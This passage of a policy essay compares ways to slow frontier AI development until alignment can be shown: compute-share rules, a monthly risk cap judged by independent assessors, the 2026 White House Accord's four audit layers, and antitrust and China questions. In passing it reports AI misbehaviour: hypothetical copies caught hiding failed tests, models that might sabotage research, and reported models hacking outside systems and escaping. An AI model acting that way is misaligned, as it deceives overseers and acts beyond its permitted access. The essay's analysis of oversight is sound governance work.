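The minimum shares would leave companies 5% of their computing power for private research. In Gan's model, if every lab cut capability research from 50% to 5%, the transition would take about 33 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40%. The extra safety research would lower that chance further. The publication rule is a clever way to avoid deciding what counts as safety research, because a company that secretly wanted to advance its capabilities would gain little from work its rivals could read the same day, although foreign rivals could read it too.

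Lifland's rule about older models resembles Amodei's wait but is longer. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait nine months before using it for research, compared with two to three months under Amodei's plan. This would be a severe restriction in a transition that might take only 18 months, but it would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or align the next model to its own goals.

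None of these three options requires anyone to measure alignment. Inspectors have to count chips, check dates and tell research apart from other work, which is difficult but much closer to what auditors already do. But the rules hold back a careful company as much as a careless one. They allow more time for alignment research but don't reward a company for making its system safer, as the risk cap would.

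### One model under a risk cap

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants thousands of copies of it to do AI research. The government's limit is 1% existential risk a month. The company submits a safety case, arguing that the model cannot evade monitoring and that the computers it runs on have no internet access. Three independent assessors study the model and the evidence. All the numbers except the limit are invented.

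| | Assessor A | Assessor B | Assessor C | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safety case | 0.8% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| After retraining the model | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The first median is above the limit, so the company cannot go ahead. It could run fewer copies, improve its monitoring or wait for better alignment methods. Instead it retrains the model with a method that is less efficient but easier to oversee. Now the median is below the limit, but the average is not. Whether the company may use the model therefore depends on whether the limit applies to the median or the average.

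If the government uses the median, the copies start work and the assessors keep watching. Suppose monitors later catch some copies hiding failed tests, and Assessor B's estimate rises to 1.4%. Unless Assessor C has become much less worried, the median is then at least 1.4%, and the company has to reduce its use of the model until the median falls below 1% again. A stronger successor would need a new safety case.

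Under such a cap, a company that has reached its limit can speed up only by becoming safer. Lifland and colleagues expect this to change how companies compete. Companies might agree to use AI algorithms that are a tenth as efficient, because that would lower everyone's risk. The cap also makes each company respond to danger that would mostly fall on other people, which reduces the hazard externality.

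Companies would still want to win, so they would look for lenient assessors. In the example, a company that could hire Assessor A alone would have passed the first time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and many investments with the highest ratings later failed. A government could prevent companies from choosing lenient assessors by assigning the assessors itself.

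A monthly cap also does not limit the total risk. A company that stayed at 1% a month for 18 months would run a 17% risk of causing an existential catastrophe. For three such companies, the total would be 42% if their risks were independent. Slowing down while staying at the cap would raise the total, because the companies would run the monthly risk for longer. A government that wanted a low total would need a much lower monthly cap or a fixed limit on total risk for the whole transition.

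Measuring risk is still the largest obstacle. Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that a company's methods would detect a higher risk, and assessors with that doubt cannot honestly distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that subjective estimates make the cap easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse. They also think the cap needs more preparation than the other options, and believe the US government could impose a simple pause with almost no preparation.

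### The White House Accord

The government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
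2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

If an auditor finds a fault under the accord, the company decides how to fix it, under its own board's supervision. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalties. Nobody outside the company can delay a model, and no finding automatically slows development.

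Supporters saw this lightness as a strength. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that trust and innovation are compatible and that companies earn trust through safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety methods.

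This case has some merit. The accord got six companies, several of them bitter rivals, to accept outside auditors in one day, while legislation takes months or years. A board committee could also be useful, because warnings are harder to ignore when they also go to independent directors. As Basu notes, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

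Critics replied that the companies were already doing some of these things and that the wording was too vague to bind them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the race. Amodei, who signed, called the accord only "a start".

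Gan reaches a similar conclusion with the model of racing labs. The accord leaves each lab free to choose its own speed, so each gains as much as before from going faster. Better audits could still make safety research more productive. If they raised its productivity by 25% and the labs didn't change speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond to the lower danger by raising their capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%. This response, a form of risk compensation, cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

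In Gan's model, making the four layers compulsory by law would not slow the race, because each lab would still choose its own speed. The model does not measure how well the audits would work, and its labs never receive surprising news. A real audit might uncover something so alarming that a board stopped a training run, as OpenAI's executives did after their model escaped. The accord could therefore help in an emergency but have little effect on the everyday pressure to go faster.

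### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, since such agreements usually raise prices. A court could view a promise among AI companies to delay better models in much the same way. Alaga and Schuett saw this as an obstacle to coordinated pausing, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Even the accord might raise antitrust problems, and Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring about its provision for regular meetings on safety standards.

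Antitrust law allows some cooperation. According to Justice Department guidance that Gan cites, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition, rather than automatically ruling them illegal. Gan thinks this supports treating agreements to limit research speed differently from agreements on prices. Even then, not every agreement to limit research speed would be legal, and a company might reasonably refuse to be the test case.

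Officials may also disagree that there is a problem. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called the country "blessed" to have at least five frontier laboratories leapfrogging each other every week. He would be right in most industries, but in Gan's model this contest for the lead drives labs to run a 75% risk.

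A government can avoid the antitrust problem by setting the pace itself, because companies that obey a law do not have to make an agreement with each other. This gives Lifland's domestic options an advantage over Amodei's second step, at least until Congress acts on his November principles.

### Rivals abroad and the state of the law

Every domestic plan faces the objection that China would keep going. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers improve their models partly by training on the outputs of American models, and they may steal algorithms or finished models. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The reply is persuasive for a short slowdown, but in a longer one a Chinese company could catch up and have less need to copy.

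Amodei would use the American lead to allow more caution, and would preserve that lead by restricting exports. He supports three bills to do this, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Tighter restrictions could lengthen the lead but might also make China less willing to join the agreement that Amodei wants as his third step.

The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a group of democracies is too small for a danger that threatens everyone. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body with broader legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. Countries outside the race would bear the risk of a catastrophe, so they have a strong claim to a say. But the plan calls for this process to begin before the next major leap in capability, and the United Nations usually moves more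 slowly than AI companies do.

President Trump has shown little interest in slowing AI development jointly with China. On the day of the accord, he said of cooperating with China, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By contrast, a new public movement called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

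As of early December 2026, no federal law makes the pace of AI development depend on evidence of alignment. The Frontier Act is before Congress, Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of its own bill, and Amodei's five principles are still an outline. The accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but those steps do not include a limit on the pace of development.
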